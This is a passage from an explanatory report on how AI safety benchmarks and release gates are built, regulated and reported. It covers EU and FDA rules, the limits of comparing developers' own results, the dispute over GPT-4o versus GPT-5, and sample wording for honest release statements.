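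The review proposes ten remedies. The table pairs the main ones with the faults they address.

| Fault | Benchmarks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | Keep exact versions, and revise them as risks change |
| Does not distinguish levels of harm | 174 | Adopt a severity scale with a stated basis |
| Relies mainly on a pass or fail rate | 166 | Weight failures by severity and by how common such requests are |
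| Tests single, isolated messages | 143 | Check the prompts against real conversations |
| Does not base its definitions on an outside standard | 131 | State whose values decide what counts as harm |

Nearly all the benchmarks (198) include an acknowledgment that their results are uncertain, but most do so in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues suggest using safety margins, as engineers do. A bridge designer assumes heavier loads than the bridge should ever carry, and an evaluator could similarly assume a higher failure rate in real use than on the test.

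They also show how to turn a failure rate into an estimate of harm, using copyright as the example. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright requests. They assume that about 1% of a medium-sized platform's 3.6 million yearly queries are of the relevant kind, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, and that the average award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year in expected awards. They treat this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it could be 100 to 1,000 times higher with very large awards or a very large platform. A developer could use a similar calculation to set margins, since a category with rare but disastrous failures needs a tighter limit than its violation rate alone would suggest.

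Some of the listed faults don't matter in a regression suite. Fixed prompts make the comparison between two versions fair, and a simple violation rate is adequate for detecting a change. The criticism applies when a developer presents that rate as a measure of risk to users. The counts are approximate because people classified the benchmarks by hand, and the paper presents them as indicative trends.

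### Where the law relies on comparing versions

Regulators do sometimes accept a comparison with an earlier model as part of their evidence, under conditions that most release gates do not meet.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety part of the code is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Its chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they drafted it assuming there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

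A company that signs the Code of Practice must normally have independent evaluators test its model. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes exceptions for a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator and for one that can show its model is "similarly safe" to a model whose compliance is already established. Comparable benchmark scores are only part of that demonstration. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that a company whose model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" is also exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report.

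A favourable comparison therefore has the legal effect of reducing outside scrutiny, so the choice of reference model is very important. Under the code, matching a predecessor that nobody has assessed is not enough. The comparison must also cover the right risks. The code deals with systemic risks, which the AI Act links to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A regression suite that found no increase in harassment would provide almost no evidence about whether a new model was better at helping someone build a weapon.

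The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. Its final guidance came out in December 2024, and the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. With such a plan, a manufacturer can make changes that the agency has approved in advance, without seeking a separate authorization for each one, as the law firm behind Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

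- the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

For example, a company might sell software that looks for fractures in X-rays and expect to retrain it on images from newer scanners. Its plan would describe the retraining, the test images and the accuracy that the new version must reach. If a new version met those conditions, the company could release it under the existing authorization. Changing the software to also look for tumours would be outside the plan.

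This is the closest legal equivalent of a release gate, because the manufacturer sets the test before it knows the result. The important difference is that the FDA reviews the plan and has already authorized the device being changed. A language model developer that wanted similar trust could submit its gate's criteria to an outside body before testing and let that body check the results against them.

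Official guidance on running benchmarks is less demanding. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary draft on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST notes that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". According to ExecutiveGov, it advises evaluators to document what they want to measure, and why, before they choose a test.

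NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, issued its own guidance on automated evaluations in July 2026. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves out refusal testing and the interpretation of results, the two subjects on which someone running a safety regression gate would most want advice.

### Why developers' own results do not rank them

The safety tables in different developers' system cards cannot be used to rank models, because they measure different things. Anthropic gives the percentage of harmless answers across 16 policy areas, OpenAI scores each category on deliberately hard prompts, and Google has reported changes from an earlier model without giving the rates.

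Converting everything to violation rates would not help much, because each company has its own policy. Google's policy forbids medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Under AILuminate, medical advice without a disclaimer is a violation. An answer that gives a correct dose with no disclaimer would pass Google's rule and fail AILuminate's, and one that gives a wrong dose with a disclaimer could do the reverse.

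The choice of prompts can matter even more. On sexual content involving minors, for example, ChatGPT agent's violation rate was zero on OpenAI's Standard set and 14.6% on the harder Production Benchmarks. If one developer published only the first figure and a competitor with an equally safe model published only the second, the competitor would look far worse because it used a better test. Ranking developers by their own results would reward those with the easiest tests.

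Graders also differ, and changing the grader, or just the wording of its instructions, can move a violation rate by many percentage points. Google warns that its safety figures are not comparable even with those in its own earlier model cards, so outsiders cannot use them to compare Google with a competitor.

### Tests built for comparison

A fair ranking needs one tester to give every model the same prompts and apply the same grader and policy. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark does this, and the *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to publish only official grades. A company that publishes a grade must name the system, the language, the benchmark version and the date it looked up the result. It may compare the grade only with others from the same version and language, not with results from other benchmarks.

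Even under these rules, the tester has to decide what counts as the model. In the version 1.0 results, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each received a grade of "Fair" on their own and "Good" with a filter that screens their output. Which grade is relevant to a buyer therefore depends on whether they will use the filter.

Differences between models can also be smaller than the error in the test. MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, mistakes by the grader and variation in the answers. In a statistical report from February 2026, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they stand for. Buyers care about the wider range, but one model's clear win over another on 1,000 test questions may be weak evidence that it would win on 1,000 new ones.

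Other organisations publish comparisons that they keep up to date, such as the Frontier Hazard Tracker from the security company Gray Swan and a leaderboard from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. FAR.AI describes its results as a "floor, not a ceiling". Testers with limited time will find some of the ways to make a model misbehave, and a more determined attacker may find others. The order of the models can also depend on which attacks the testers use. Attacks developed against one generation of Gemma seldom worked on another, so a tester who built attacks against one company's model and reused them on the rest would probably make the rest look safer than they are.

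A ranking also depends on whether it measures harm per conversation or total harm across users. Yu and colleagues wrote a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health, then combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. But both models fell below the study's standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. The gap in estimated harm comes from popularity, since the study gives ChatGPT almost 20 times Claude's share of users (59% versus 3%). Estimated harm is proportional to that share, so a ratio of only 14 implies that GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better per conversation.

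A public health official would reasonably look at the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would reasonably look at the rate per conversation. Neither should rely heavily on these estimates, which are presented as illustrations. They depend on rough assumptions about use, and the model that graded the answers agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 checked items.

### The dispute over GPT-4o and GPT-5

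People can disagree about what a test measured even when it compares two models from the same company. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave the same 120 prompts to GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. It counted 52 harmful answers (43%) from GPT-4o and 63 (53%) from GPT-5. The group had used GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, while most people use ChatGPT, which has additional safeguards.

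The objection is partly valid, because the result does not show how often ChatGPT users received harmful answers. But the result still matters to companies that build products on the API, and to their customers, who may have no safeguards except those the company adds. The objection also does not show that the chatbot became safer when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Someone would have to test both models in both settings to find out.

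The test's small size is a separate weakness. If the two models' results are treated as independent samples, the difference of 9.2 percentage points has a standard error of 6.4 points, so chance could easily explain it. A paired comparison could be more decisive, but the increase would be significant in a two-sided McNemar's test only if the models disagreed on no more than 25 of the 120 prompts.

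Other evidence on the same upgrade is also mixed. In the study by Ford and colleagues, the result depended on how harmful an answer had to be to count. The campaign group's result is a good reason to run a larger test in both settings, but it does not settle which model was safer.

### What to write in a release report

The NIST draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, state the uncertainty and avoid generalizing beyond what the benchmark covers, according to ExecutiveGov. For a candidate that has passed its gate, a developer could follow that advice with statements like these, which use invented results:

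1. "On 500 harassment prompts, version 2 broke our policy 15 times and version 1 broke it 20 times. The upper limit for any increase is 0.4 percentage points, within the one-point margin we set before testing."
2. "We tested single messages in English, with the system prompt and filters that our app used on 1 June. We did not test long conversations, tools or users under 18."
3. "Version 2 answered all 1,000 of our prompts about child sexual exploitation safely. If it failed on more than 0.3% of such prompts, a clean result would be less than 5% likely."

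The first statement gives the counts, the margin and the uncertainty, so a reader can check the pass. From the second, the school would learn that nobody has tested the assistant for its pupils. The third shows how much a clean result can rule out if the prompts are independent and the grader misses nothing. A developer that knows its grader's error rates should report them with this third statement.

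The same results would not support these statements:

1. "Independent testing certifies that version 2 is safe."
2. "Version 2 is safer than other companies' models."
3. "People who use version 2 will see a quarter less harassment."

A developer that calls a pass a certificate misstates who did the testing and doesn't name a requirement, system or use. To rank models, the developer would need results from a common test, and should name the version, the date and the configuration of each model.

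The third claim is a forecast based on a fall from 20 violations to 15. The prompts in the suite are not a sample of what people send, and OpenAI's challenging prompts were a poor guide to changes in real use. The results don't support even the more modest claim that version 2 is safer than version 1 on harassment prompts of this kind. Version 2 did better on eleven prompts and worse on six, but two equally safe models would produce a split at least that favourable to version 2 about 17% of the time.
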